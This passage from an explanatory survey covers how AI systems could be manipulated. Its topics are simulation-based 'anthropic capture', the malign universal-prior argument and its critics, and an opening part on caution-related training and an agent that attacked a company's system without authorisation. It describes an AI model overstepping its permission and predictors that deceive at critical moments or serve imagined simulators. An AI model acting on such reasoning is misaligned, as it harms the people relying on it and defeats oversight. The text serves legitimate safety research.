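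Caution might also make models less useful in ordinary work. Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's final training some environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Weak evidence suggested that these environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, although that version also differed in other ways. The company now considers the decision a mistake and doubts that the environments caused the laziness. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, better than Mythos 5's 4.1 (lower is better). These results come from the developer's own simulated tests, but they suggest that caution reduces usefulness less than Anthropic had feared.

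The rule doesn't help when an AI knows its surroundings are real but is wrong about having permission. Opus 4.7 made this mistake, and the espionage group's story encouraged the same mistake. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it always conceded that nobody had. But the question was a leading one, and in the Oracle Poisoning experiments a general challenge made models give up sound conclusions as readily as false ones. Asking the system's owner would be more reliable, provided the attacker doesn't control the reply.

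The rule also gives no clear answer when both acting and doing nothing could cause harm. Suppose an agent that runs a water supply gets a contamination warning, which may be genuine, a drill or a forgery. If the agent treats it as real, it cuts off a town's water, which may be what a forger wants. If it ignores a genuine warning, people may be poisoned. Both outcomes would be real, so the agent still has to judge how likely the warning is to be true and how bad each mistake would be.

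## How could someone who never contacts an AI change what it believes?

The attackers discussed so far all show their target something, such as a forged document, a false search result or a cover story. A distant simulator would send its target nothing. An AI that asked what was causing its observations might conclude that it was probably in a simulation, work out what the people running the simulation wanted, and start doing it. This could happen even if those people were in another galaxy or did not exist. The attack is still theoretical, and the idea behind it began as a plan to protect humanity from AI.

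### From a deterrent to an attack

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that people publicly promise that if they ever built a friendly AI, they would have it create a copy of the dangerous AI that might have arisen instead. The copy would receive the same observations as the original, so neither could tell which it was. In Nelson's example, the AI's goal is to calculate something to 400 decimal places, and it is about to destroy humanity to get the computing power. The copy's makers would let it finish the calculation if it spared humanity, and would switch it off before then if it didn't. A real rogue AI that had read the promise online would have to consider that it might be the copy.

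Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) notes a similar case from a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In the paper, a villain called Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let this deter him, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

Nelson thought his plan would probably fail, but he didn't consider its chance of success negligible. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its programmers might have built it to assume that its world is real. It might also have a rule against letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments.

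The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea *anthropic capture* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in a particular situation. Like Nelson, Bostrom saw the idea as a possible way to control an AI, because an AI that suspects it is in a simulation may try to please whoever runs the simulation.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noticed that this is also a security problem. If humans could steer an AI this way, so could anyone else with enough computing power and an interest in what the AI does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, called the attack *probable environment hacking*, because it changes which environment the AI thinks it is most likely to be in. He compared it to a network attack that gives an outsider full control of a computer. *Modeling distant superintelligences*,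 a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, lists it among several risks of letting an AI think about distant superintelligences, including the risk that the AI might give in to blackmail from a mind it has only imagined.

### How the attack would work

Suppose an AI's goal is to do what its programmers want. It knows them only through the words they type, so it has to work out who or what is producing those words.

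1. The AI asks what causes its observations. The obvious answer is people at keyboards.
2. It considers that superintelligent systems elsewhere might want to influence AIs like it. Such an AI could go on to control a large part of the universe, and simulating it many times would cost far less than that is worth.
3. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation. If there are 1,000 copies and one original, and it can't tell which it is, the odds are 1,000 to 1.
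4. It predicts what the simulators will do. They control everything in the simulated world, including who its "programmers" are, what they want and what follows from each choice.
5. It acts on that prediction. If it is in fact the original, it is now serving the simulators' wishes in the real world.

The AI couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation by looking around more carefully, because a good enough simulation looks the same as the real world. Its conclusion therefore depends on how many copies of itself it thinks exist and how it reasons about being one of them.

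The harm comes entirely from the AI's own beliefs about the simulators. An AI that believes in simulators will act on what it thinks they want, even if they don't exist. Real simulators can't affect an AI that never thinks about them, even by running a billion copies of it.

Simulators would prefer that the AI expect simulations without their having to run any, but an AI that realized this would have no reason to believe in the simulations. The attack avoids this problem if the AI expects the simulators to use a *logical decision theory*, under which an agent chooses as if its choice also determined what anyone who accurately predicts it will conclude. Such a simulator would run the simulations, because it would reason that if it decided not to, the AI would predict that too.

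Yudkowsky expected the attack to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about the causes of its observations in a way that treats it as part of the physical world, which researchers call *naturalized induction*, or in some similar way.
- It thinks distant superintelligences are likely to use a logical decision theory and to care about what happens in its part of the universe.
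- Someone can change what it tries to do by changing what it believes about its surroundings.

The second condition seems the most demanding, since the AI has to predict the reasoning and wishes of minds it has never observed. A commenter on Arbital dismissed a related worry, that an AI might imagine a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the imagined mind takes over. The commenter argued that an AI that powerful would also be thinking about how to think, so the important question is whether it judges its own robustness correctly. That reply is less reassuring about anthropic capture, because an AI could fully understand its own weaknesses and still have good reason to think it is in a simulation.

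### An honest oracle that advises surrender

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, illustrates the problem with a story about an oracle, an AI that only answers questions and always tries honestly to predict what people will observe after each decision. Humanity must choose between fighting a neighbouring alien civilisation and giving in to its territorial demands. Humanity asks the oracle how likely the President is to approve of each choice ten years later.

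By any normal calculation, humans would almost certainly win a war, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust, so the President would probably prefer war. But the oracle also reasons that someone could, with little computation, simulate an oracle at a moment like this, in a simulation containing only the oracle and its observations. For every real decision of this kind, there could be millions of simulated ones. One natural reason to run them would be to influence oracles like itself, so it tries to predict what the simulators want.

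The oracle judges that human values are unusual among civilisations and that the aliens' values are more common, so most simulators probably favour the aliens. Those simulators would show the oracle a satisfied President if it recommended surrender and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war, so it recommends surrender.

The oracle hasn't lied or, by its own standard, made a mistake. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, and the simulators behave as it expects. An oracle that reasons this way then predicts correctly in every simulation and is wrong only in the real case, where the humans who asked the question live.

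Matolcsi identifies two causes of the failure. One is that the humans and the oracle can reasonably assign different probabilities to being in a simulation. In the story, a farmer whose planet is going to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his whole life just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it heard from him.

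The other cause, which Matolcsi considers more important, is that the humans asked the oracle for a probability, which leaves out how much is at stake in each case. A decision in the real world may affect a large part of the universe, while one in a small simulation affects almost nothing else, so people who care about the consequences should give the real case much more weight than its probability alone would suggest.

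Simulators might want things other than territory. Matolcsi points out that they would all benefit if a civilisation handed power to an AI built to work out what simulators value and serve those values. He regards a better-known argument, which weights explanations by the length of the program needed to describe them, as a special case of his own. He concedes that none of this probably matters in practice for now, because truthful oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

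### Two rules for locating oneself

Suppose an AI gives a 10 percent probability to a world that contains the real AI and 1,000 indistinguishable simulated copies, and 90 percent to a world that contains only the real one. The probability it should give to being a copy depends on a rule for reasoning about one's own location, and philosophers disagree about which rule is right. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes the two main rules.

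Under the *self-sampling assumption*, an agent reasons as if it were a random pick from all the observers that actually exist in its reference class, which is the set of observers it counts as relevantly like itself. Under the *self-indication assumption*, the agent reasons as if it were a random pick from all the observers that could have existed, so it gives more weight to worlds with more observers.

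Casper explains the difference with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. The self-sampling assumption gives one half, because waking up gives her no evidence about the coin. The self-indication assumption gives one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads.

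For the AI, if the reference class contains only the real AI and its copies, the self-sampling assumption gives

0.1 × 1,000/1,001 ≈ 10 percent

and the self-indication assumption gives

(0.1 × 1,000) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,001) = 100/101 ≈ 99 percent

If the AI were certain that the copies existed, both rules would give 99.9 percent. They differ only when the AI is unsure whether the copies exist.

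The choice of rule can reverse the oracle's advice. Suppose the real President would approve of war with 95 percent probability and of surrender with 10 percent. Suppose also that 51 percent of simulators favour surrender and 49 percent favour war, and that each shows an approving President only for the choice it favours. The oracle would then make these predictions.

| Rule | Probability of being in a simulation | President approves of surrender | President approves of war |
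|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 99% | 50.6% | 49.5% |
| Self-sampling | 10% | 14.1% | 90.4% |

An oracle that uses the self-indication assumption would let a slim majority among imagined simulators outweigh strong evidence about the real world. If it used the self-sampling assumption instead, it would recommend war even if every simulator favoured surrender.

Under the self-indication assumption, a larger number of copies can also make up for a low probability that the copies exist. If the AI gives only a 1 percent probability to the world with copies, but that world contains a million of them, it will be 99.99 percent sure that it is a copy. Under the self-sampling assumption, it would give that conclusion a probability of only 1 percent.

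That assumption doesn't always give such a cautious answer, however. Suppose that the reference class also includes 999 ordinary observers, who exist in both worlds. In the world without copies, only one observer in 1,000 is in the AI's position. In the world with copies, 1,001 out of 2,000 are. Being in the AI's position is therefore about 500 times as likely in the second world, and the AI's probability of being a copy rises to about 98 percent. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* uses similar reasoning to argue that people who could influence the design of a superintelligent AI should think it more likely that they are in a simulation, because simulators would be particularly interested in them.

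Casper shows that whether an adversary can exploit the rule a developer chooses also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Suppose Sleeping Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins $16 on tails and loses $13 on heads. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. If she gives heads a probability of one half and treats each bet as a separate choice, she will accept them all and lose $2 however the coin lands. The self-indication assumption would make her refuse the later bets. But a different set of bets exploits users of either rule if they treat their present choice as evidence of what they will choose on the other day.

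### Models trained only to predict

In 2023, alignment researchers applied the argument to models trained only to predict data, such as language models before post-training. Such a model needs some representation of how events in the world become the text it receives. This process acts as a kind of camera for the model.

If a model considers every explanation that fits its data, it will consider that a simulation produces the data. It might then predict that the simulators will suddenly change the world, and anyone who relied on that prediction would be acting on the simulators' supposed plans. If the model instead represents the source of its data as a specific physical process, such as a company collecting web pages, it has no reason to predict what a simulated version of that process would produce.

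An unusual prompt could lead a model to conclude that it is probably in a simulation, even if it starts out thinking this very unlikely. Suppose the model gives a simulation a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a user asks it to continue a document about an event that had a one-in-a-million chance of happening naturally. If simulators would certainly have staged that event, the odds rise to about 100 to 1 in favor of a simulation. The true figure should be lower, because simulators could have staged many other events instead. The risk still matters because someone who wants exceptional work from a predictor may describe unusual circumstances, such as a scientific breakthrough that hasn't happened yet.

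A trained model might never represent the possibility that it is in a simulation, because that possibility doesn't help it predict its training data. But if it learned a general method of searching through possible explanations, it would come across this one too.

### Could humans restrain a hostile AI this way?

Some people still hope to use anthropic capture as Nelson intended. *Message to Any Future AI* argues to future AI systems that they are probably in a simulation that tests whether they are benevolent towards humans. Casper suggests that developers could encourage this belief by telling an early system that they had simulated its precursors before building them for real. He warns that the belief may fade if the supposed simulators never intervene.

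*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives a more detailed proposal. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads across the universe, it should spend a small part of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a hostile AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe if it meets two conditions. It must leave the humans on Earth alive and free, and it must change its own code so that it will never harm them. It must make this change before it becomes capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that doesn't meet these conditions can expect at most a computer to run on.

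Suppose a real AI is trying to make as many paperclips as possible and suspects that it may be in one of these simulations. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in the simulation. Sparing Earth therefore benefits it on average if the probability it assigns to the simulation is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. In the earlier example, the probability was slightly higher than that even under the self-sampling assumption.

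Matolcsi describes several ways the plan could fail. The AI might ignore hypothetical simulators, or think of so many kinds of simulator that humans no longer stand out. It might also kill a great many people during the takeover, because winning quickly would matter more to it than losing part of the reward. Sparing Earth might also mean giving up more than one planet, because it could slow the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that a one-year delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, but replies that the simulators could increase the reward to make up for such losses.

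Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, doubts that humanity would have enough resources for the plan. If success depended on 75 coin tosses all landing the right way, so few possible worlds would succeed that their inhabitants could barely secure one star for the worlds that failed, even by trading away everything they had.

Soares also argues that the simulators couldn't single out the right AI without running many extra simulations. They don't know which AI took over in the worlds where humanity failed, so they have to guess. If their guesses contain N more bits of uncertainty than the real distribution of such AIs, they need about 2^N times as many simulations to compensate. That is about a thousand times as many for N = 10 and about 10^30 times as many for N = 100, which is more than any civilisation could run. He compares the problem to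 guessing how the particles are arranged in a gas that began in one corner of a box and has since spread out. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement, but extremely hard to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

Matolcsi replies that the simulators don't need to find the right AI. Suppose a real AI wants paperclips and a simulated AI wants corkscrews. If neither can tell whether it is the real one, both have a reason to give up a planet.

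He adds that working out which worlds could really have arisen is as hard for the AI as it is for the simulators. A surprising detail, such as the name of the person who built the AI, therefore counts equally against being in the real world and being in a simulation. If half of all civilisations succeed and each of those runs two simulations, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that has taken over should then assign a probability of two thirds to being in a simulation.

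The disagreement depends on how much the AI can learn from the details of its world. If it could calculate which histories actually follow from the laws of physics, it would recognise most simulations as guesses, and the plan would fail because making convincing ones would take too many resources. If it can't do that calculation, it can't use those details to tell a simulation from reality. Soares expects it to settle on the simpler explanation, that it is real, but he acknowledges that there is no satisfactory theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason about this.

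If Soares is right, the difficulty of singling out an AI would also hinder hostile simulators. They could run more simulations than Matolcsi's humans, because they would gain everything the AI went on to control instead of a single planet, but 2^N soon exceeds the number anyone could run. This difficulty protects an AI only if the AI takes it into account, because an AI that underestimated it would expect simulations that nobody could run and act on that expectation.

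## Does a preference for simple explanations open the way to manipulation?

An AI that tries to count simulations of itself can reach strange conclusions, but few systems have reason to do this. Favouring simple explanations is more common, and Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that it could expose a predictor to the same sort of manipulator. His argument concerns an idealised predictor that nobody can build. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last updated in February 2026, lists ten posts on the argument and its variations. Their authors disagree about whether it is sound and whether it matters for real AI.

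### Weighing explanations by their length

Any set of observations fits many theories that disagree about what comes next. The *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, weighs such theories by length. It counts every computer program as a possible explanation and gives shorter programs more weight. If x is a string of observations written in 0s and 1s, its prior probability is

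M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

with the sum over all programs p whose output begins with x, and with ℓ(p) standing for the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. A program that is 20 bits shorter than its rival has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times as much weight, so a saving of 20 bits is worth about a million to one.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of predicting the digit that follows 0101. The prior, M, is used to compare M(01010) with M(01011). This is equivalent to discarding every program that got the first four digits wrong, then adding up the weights of the remaining programs that predict each next digit. Two programs that both fit the data keep their original odds relative to each other, because the data is equally probable under each. If the shorter program starts with a million-to-one advantage, it therefore keeps that advantage until the two disagree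 and the longer one turns out to be right.

A program's running time has no effect on its weight, so a shorter program that simulates a universe for billions of years gets more weight than a longer one that finishes in a second.

Length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because a program can begin with a translator, but that amount can be large. Xu invents a clumsy version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times. For almost any task that needs a long program, the shortest one in this language starts with a clumsily typed command that runs the rest as ordinary Python. If the designers of the clumsy version had removed a dangerous feature of Python, this command would bring it back. The shortest explanation of a set of data may likewise rely on something that nobody meant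 to include.

### What the error bound allows

Predictions from the universal prior come with a strong guarantee. Suppose that a program of length L produces everything the predictor will ever observe. That program is one of the terms in the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^(−L), however long x becomes. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the predictor gave to each observation just before it arrived, their product is at least M(x). Therefore

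p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≥ 2^(−L)

and taking logarithms gives

(−log₂ p₁) + (−log₂ p₂) + … + (−log₂ pₙ) ≤ L

Each term on the left is the measure of error that training reduces in a language model, expressed in bits. For example, giving the truth a one-in-a-million chance produces an error of about 20 bits. If the world is partly random, the same bound holds on average for how much the error exceeds that of someone who knew the true probabilities.

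If L is 1,000 bits, the average error over a billion observations is at most a millionth of a bit. But the bound limits only the total error. A total of 1,000 bits allows the predictor to assign the true outcome a probability of one in a million on 50 occasions, and the bound doesn't prevent one of them from being the most important decision.

Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) disagree about this. One cites the bound as a reason for confidence. Another replies that a predictor with its own goals could stay well within the bound and wait as long as it liked before making a false prediction. It could also lie about the results of choices that its users were unlikely to make. If it predicts that opening a valve will destroy a factory, and the operators leave the valve shut, no observation will show that the prediction was false.

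### A universe inside a short program

Xu asks why any program would wait for the right moment to make a false prediction, using the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the entire universe from its beginning.

A program that simulates the whole universe may be shorter than one that describes the Earth directly or lists everything a person senses. The Earth contains about 10⁵¹ electrons, so describing its state directly would take about 10⁵¹ bits, while a person takes in only about 10¹⁶ bits through the senses in a lifetime. The universe may have simple laws and a simple beginning, and the Earth then forms as the program runs. But the program still has to locate the right person, and the instructions for that could be long. Christiano argues that producing the same sensory data by way of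 a different universe might take a shorter program.

1. Very short programs can produce whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, already produces intricate behaviour.
2. Some of these universes run long enough for intelligent agents to evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. Agents who work out their own physics may notice that it is simple. Programs that contain them then carry a lot of weight in the universal prior, so their actions affect the predictions of anyone who uses it. Some agents will want to exploit this.
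4. They look for worlds in which someone is about to base an important decision on the prior. They then reproduce that person's observations at a place in their own universe where a short program might read them.
5. The program that runs the agents' universe and reads that place now fits the person's data perfectly. If it is shorter than the program that runs the person's own universe and finds the person in it, it dominates the prediction.
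6. When the decision arrives, the agents write a continuation that leads the person to do what they want.

Humans could in principle do the same. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could make this program output any message by moving iron on and off the Moon. The program would have very little weight because its instructions are arbitrary, but a civilisation that wanted influence could look for a place that takes fewer bits to describe. The decisions most worth influencing would include which program to write and run next, since the answer might be a program that serves the agents exerting the influence.

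Xu argues that a plan to cheat adds nothing to such a program's length, because the program contains the laws of a universe rather than an instruction to cheat, and the agents who evolve there think of the plan themselves. The program would therefore not lose to an honest rival just because "predict correctly, then cheat" is a longer instruction than "predict correctly".

### Counting the bits

Xu estimates that the laws of the Game of Life take about 4 to 6 bytes in a favourable language. A starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square takes another 8 bytes, and a rule for reading one cell at long intervals takes 2 more. The total is about 16 bytes, and Xu allows a range from 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits).

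The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. The smallest pattern known to grow forever has 10 cells, and a pattern of 12 cells copies itself in a related game, but growing and copying are far simpler than evolving a mind. Xu also points out that the observations before an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information, so even 1,000 bytes is small by comparison. That comparison doesn't settle much, because an honest program can also explain the megabyte by simulating a world, and only the difference in length between the two programs matters.

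The agents gain an advantage by choosing their targets. They have to share their influence among all the observers they imitate, so each halving of the number of targets saves one bit on those that remain. Xu guesses that one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest them, which saves about 10 bits. They can also ignore everyone whose version of the prior uses a language in which the agents' universe is hard to describe. If only one world in a million or a billion uses a suitable version, that saves another 20 to 30 bits. Together, the two savings multiply the agents' weight on their chosen targets by between a billion and a trillion.

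Charlie Steiner, who wrote one of the posts in the LessWrong index, expected the argument to fail because there would be too few simple worlds to manipulate all the complicated ones. He changed his mind when he compared the two programs part by part.

| What the program must specify | Physical explanation | Manipulating explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of a universe | Perhaps a few hundred bits | Probably similar |
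| How to read out observations | The design of the observer, taken to be a simple computer: under a few thousand bits | A conspicuous place in the agents' universe: probably somewhat less |
| Which observations to produce | One computer out of all those of the same design, anywhere in the universe and in any of its quantum branches: probably the longest part | One user of the prior out of all its users in all universes: short if there are few |

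The last row determines the result of the comparison. To single out a user of the prior, the agents must specify the user's universe and then the user within it. If only one person there ever uses the prior, the second step takes almost no extra information. But if every computer of the same design uses it, the agents must pick from as many candidates as there are in the physical explanation, and they lose their advantage. Steiner adds an exception for someone who stands out, such as the first person in a universe to base a crucial decision on the prior.

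The result can depend heavily on how many computers use the prior, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the laws take 300 bits in either universe, the reading rule takes 3,000, and picking out one computer among all similar ones takes 10,000. The physical explanation then needs 13,300 bits. If only one computer uses the prior, the manipulating explanation needs 300 + 3,000 + 300 = 3,600 bits, which is 9,700 fewer. If all the similar computers use it, the manipulating explanation needs 13,600 bits, which is 300 more than the physical one and makes it about 10⁹⁰ times less probable.

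The shorter explanation therefore wins by an enormous margin, but nobody can estimate these lengths to within a few dozen bits. One reviewer of Xu's post complained that it never tried to compare the number of universes that might manipulate people with the number of people they might manipulate. Steiner counts more carefully, but he calls his own figures wild estimates. The accounting shows that the manipulating explanation could win, and that each user of the prior would be easier to target if there were fewer of them.

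### Can the agents study their targets?

No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, because doing so would require knowing what every possible program eventually outputs. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose objection is also in the LessWrong index, argues that this undermines the agents' plan. The agents can influence the exact prior, but they live inside a program, so they can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but an approximation designed for practical use would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a universe until minds evolve is extremely slow. On this view, the agents couldn't influence the approximations whose users they can simulate.

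One reply is that manipulators don't need a perfect simulation. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess what will make the government trust her without building a copy of it. Steiner has a more precise answer for a world that somehow contains the exact prior. The agents could simulate that world until someone first consults the prior, and copy the observations up to then. To continue, they could try every possible answer the prior might give, which takes one extra bit of description for each bit of the answer. The physical explanation can't calculate the answer either, so it needs the same number of extra bits.

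Nostalgebraist doubts that the agents' approximations can safely be treated as small errors. The prior that the agents study contains the agents studying it, so a slight inaccuracy at one level might grow at the next. A commenter answers that chess programs handle a similar regress quite well even if they assume that play several moves ahead is random. Neither side has a formal model that would settle this. Steiner's reply seems to save the argument for the exact prior, but it doesn't address the objection that practical approximations would exclude slow programs.

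### Would they know where to write?

A critic argued in 2021 that the agents couldn't know which part of their universe the program reads. A program's output leaves no trace inside the world it simulates, so no experiment could reveal whether the program reads a particular cell, or whether a pattern there stands for 0 or 1. If the agents believed that their world existed only because its output had matched someone's data so far, it might be sensible for them to change nothing.

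Christiano answered that the agents don't need to know this. They can easily write the same message in many places and in many forms. Suppose they encode it in pulses of light, with one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program that swaps the two frequencies gets every earlier bit wrong, so the victim's data rules it out before the crucial moment. The only programs left are those that happen to read the message as the agents intended.

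He also pointed out that the physical explanation has the same difficulty, because no short rule naturally reads the data from one camera on Earth. If the universe were a Game of Life, the camera's records would be a scattered arrangement of cells in some moving object, and describing where to find them would take many bits. A civilisation trying to be easy to read could probably be read with a shorter rule than a camera not built for that purpose.

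The critic then estimated the number of bits involved. He allowed 18 bits for agents to evolve, 18 for the program not to have produced output before they do, 40 for them to guess well where it reads, 15 for them to decide to imitate users of the prior, and 5 for them to cheat in the end, for a total of 96. He thought a harmless program could pick out the observations of important decision-makers directly in about 30 bits. He later lowered the 40 to 25, which still left the harmless program with a 51-bit advantage.

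Christiano doubted the 30-bit estimate, because the harmless program needs a definition of an important decision, while intelligent agents can recognise one for themselves. He also noted that the estimates of 15 and 5 bits together imply that only one civilisation in a million would attempt the manipulation, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. The two men were by then disagreeing about the motives of hypothetical civilisations, and observation is unlikely to settle the question.

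### Rivals and running costs

Xu gives two reasons to doubt that many civilisations with different goals would cancel out each other's efforts. If they expected to, they wouldn't try. First, weight falls so quickly with length that one simple universe may outweigh all the others combined. Second, civilisations with different values will care about different decisions, so few may compete over any one of them. Even 100 equally powerful rivals could agree that each would act with a probability of 1 percent. Each would then give up about 7 bits and still expect a hundredth of the gains, which might be worthwhile if the gains were a universe.

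The agents would also have to devote computing power to the attempt. The universal prior does not penalise long running times, but computers that simulate other worlds can't do anything else in the meantime. Xu replies that a civilisation could spread this computation over a great many targets, and that some universes may have far more computing power than others. The reply is weaker if a target's decision depends on fine details of its history, because the agents would then need very accurate simulations. Christiano adds that a civilisation could reduce its expected computing use by making the attempt with a probability of only 1 percent. This would again carry a penalty of about 7 bits, which is tiny compared with the hundreds or thousands of bits at stake in Steiner's comparison.

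### Wyeth's partial change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason. If the universal prior is the right way to form beliefs, and a predictor using it takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, then perhaps everyone should. The predictor would then have reached an unwelcome conclusion without being attacked. Wyeth gave up this defence after discussions at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University.

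A gap in the universal prior persuaded Wyeth. The prior's programs produce streams of observations, but it gives no extra weight to streams that reach a thinking machine over streams that come from, say, the inside of a star. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, and probably has sensors, a computer and people who built it. A predictor that uses the universal prior needs extra bits to specify all of this. The manipulating explanation doesn't need extra bits for much of this, because simulators who want to influence decisions will simulate only places where someone makes decisions. Wyeth compares this to telling someone who believes that minds are separate from matter that they would be very unlikely to be a conscious being instead of a rock, unless a conscious being had created the universe with them in mind.

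Wyeth still thinks the argument requires a lot of the attacking world, which he calls Adversaria. It has to be simple, and it has to evolve intelligent life, because a program with intelligence written into it could more easily target the victim directly. Life has to appear fairly soon, since very late moments may take too many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need plenty of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes, a wish Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rival civilisations that they can't easily reason about. The victim's world, Predictoria, has to be computable and preferably simple too. Its predictor must be able to reason about Adversaria, or fear of Adversaria can't affect what anyone in Predictoria does.

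These demands aren't independent, so one can't simply multiply their probabilities. For instance, both the simulations and the reasoning about rivals would be easier in a universe with abundant computing power.

Wyeth also expects the manipulators to lose influence over time. The program has to specify when they intervene, and only so many moments have short descriptions. Descriptions of 20 bits, for example, can pick out at most about a million moments. Each such moment that passes without an intervention is evidence against the manipulating explanation. But new moments with short descriptions become rare only gradually, so a predictor might still allow for an intervention after many years, particularly around important events. He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. He isn't sure that the question has any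 bearing on AI safety.

### Does the argument reach real systems?

Steiner accepts the argument for the exact prior but denies that it matters for AI safety. Nobody can calculate the exact prior, and the approximations people use, such as fixed-size neural networks, can't run a program that evolves a civilisation, so no such civilisation can control their output. A system might try to work out by abstract reasoning what the manipulators would want, but Steiner thinks it would fail, because humans live in a universe that may have simple laws and yet their desires are not simple.

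Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in a review below Xu's post. She thinks that Xu and others treat the problem as a peculiarity of the universal prior, when its real source is more general. In her view, three things are enough to expose an AI:

- It favours simple explanations, as any powerful reasoner must.
- It is a *Cartesian agent*, whose hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, as if it stood outside the world it models.
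- It can reason well enough to estimate what kinds of civilisation exist across possible universes and what they tend to want.

Kosoy illustrates this with a story about a being who wakes with no memories inside a chalk circle. Seven wizards explain that they have summoned it to save their world, and it finds that it wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands the world's laws well enough to do so, but it keeps wondering why it is this being and not a wizard or a milkmaid. The world's laws don't explain this, but a simulation would, because simulators who wanted to influence a powerful being would have chosen exactly this point of view. The being concludes that the simulators really summoned it, and sets out to serve them.

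The being's question corresponds to what researchers call a *bridge rule*, the part of a hypothesis that connects a model of the world to the agent's own observations. A Cartesian agent needs a bridge rule, and the true hypothesis may need a long one, while the manipulators can make theirs short. The last two rows of Steiner's table show the same difference in length. Kosoy doesn't think this difference depends on unlimited computing power. An AI can think about the manipulators in general terms without running their universe. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, also avoids the universal prior, by counting simulations instead of bits.

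A commenter objected that people don't reason like the being in the circle. He couldn't imagine giving any argument of this kind more than 95 percent confidence, and he expected concrete loyalties to outweigh abstract speculation. Kosoy replied that people already do counterintuitive things because they believe gods will send them to heaven or hell. She also asked him to imagine that the theory of simulators explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. That would be strong evidence, but no such explanation exists, and her case depends on an AI eventually finding something like it. She says her account is informal and leaves the mathematics for later.

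Steiner and Kosoy mainly disagree about whether an AI could learn enough about the manipulators through abstract reasoning to affect its decisions. Steiner's reasons apply well to current systems, which don't assign probabilities to every possible universe. They are weaker for a future system that could reason about such things much better than people can. Developers might be able to avoid the problem without settling this question, for instance by penalising slow programs, randomising the prior, or giving an AI hypotheses that are about the physical world rather than about its own observations.

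Christiano has extended the argument to neural networks in a version that does not depend on other universes. Training selects one network from the vast number that would fit the data, and it favours some kinds over others, so it has its own prior. If that prior is poor, the network that predicts best may contain a goal-directed process whose reasoning improves on the prior. Such a process might predict accurately only because accuracy serves its goal, and might stop doing so when nobody could check. Christiano thought it unclear how serious this would be in practice.

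Steiner regards the two problems as similar only in structure. Agents appear in the universal prior because its programs can run long enough for minds to evolve, whereas a network would develop a goal-directed process because it is useful for the task. The estimates of how many bits it takes to specify a universe therefore don't indicate how likely a network is to contain such a process. The weakness of the error bound does apply to both problems, since a good average score on any test still allows rare errors at critical moments.

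For both versions, much depends on whether someone can check the predictions. Another reviewer of Xu's post observed that enough data will eliminate manipulators from the universal prior in any computable world, so one could in theory train the predictor for a long time before asking it anything important. This guarantee fails if the predictor's output affects the world, as it would in reality. A commenter replied that the manipulators could also behave well until they recognised an important decision on which no feedback would arrive in time. The commenter still thought the problem unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it arises only if the predictor is much weaker than the agents in its own prior, and developers have other reasons to avoid that.

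### A prior that locks an agent into one policy

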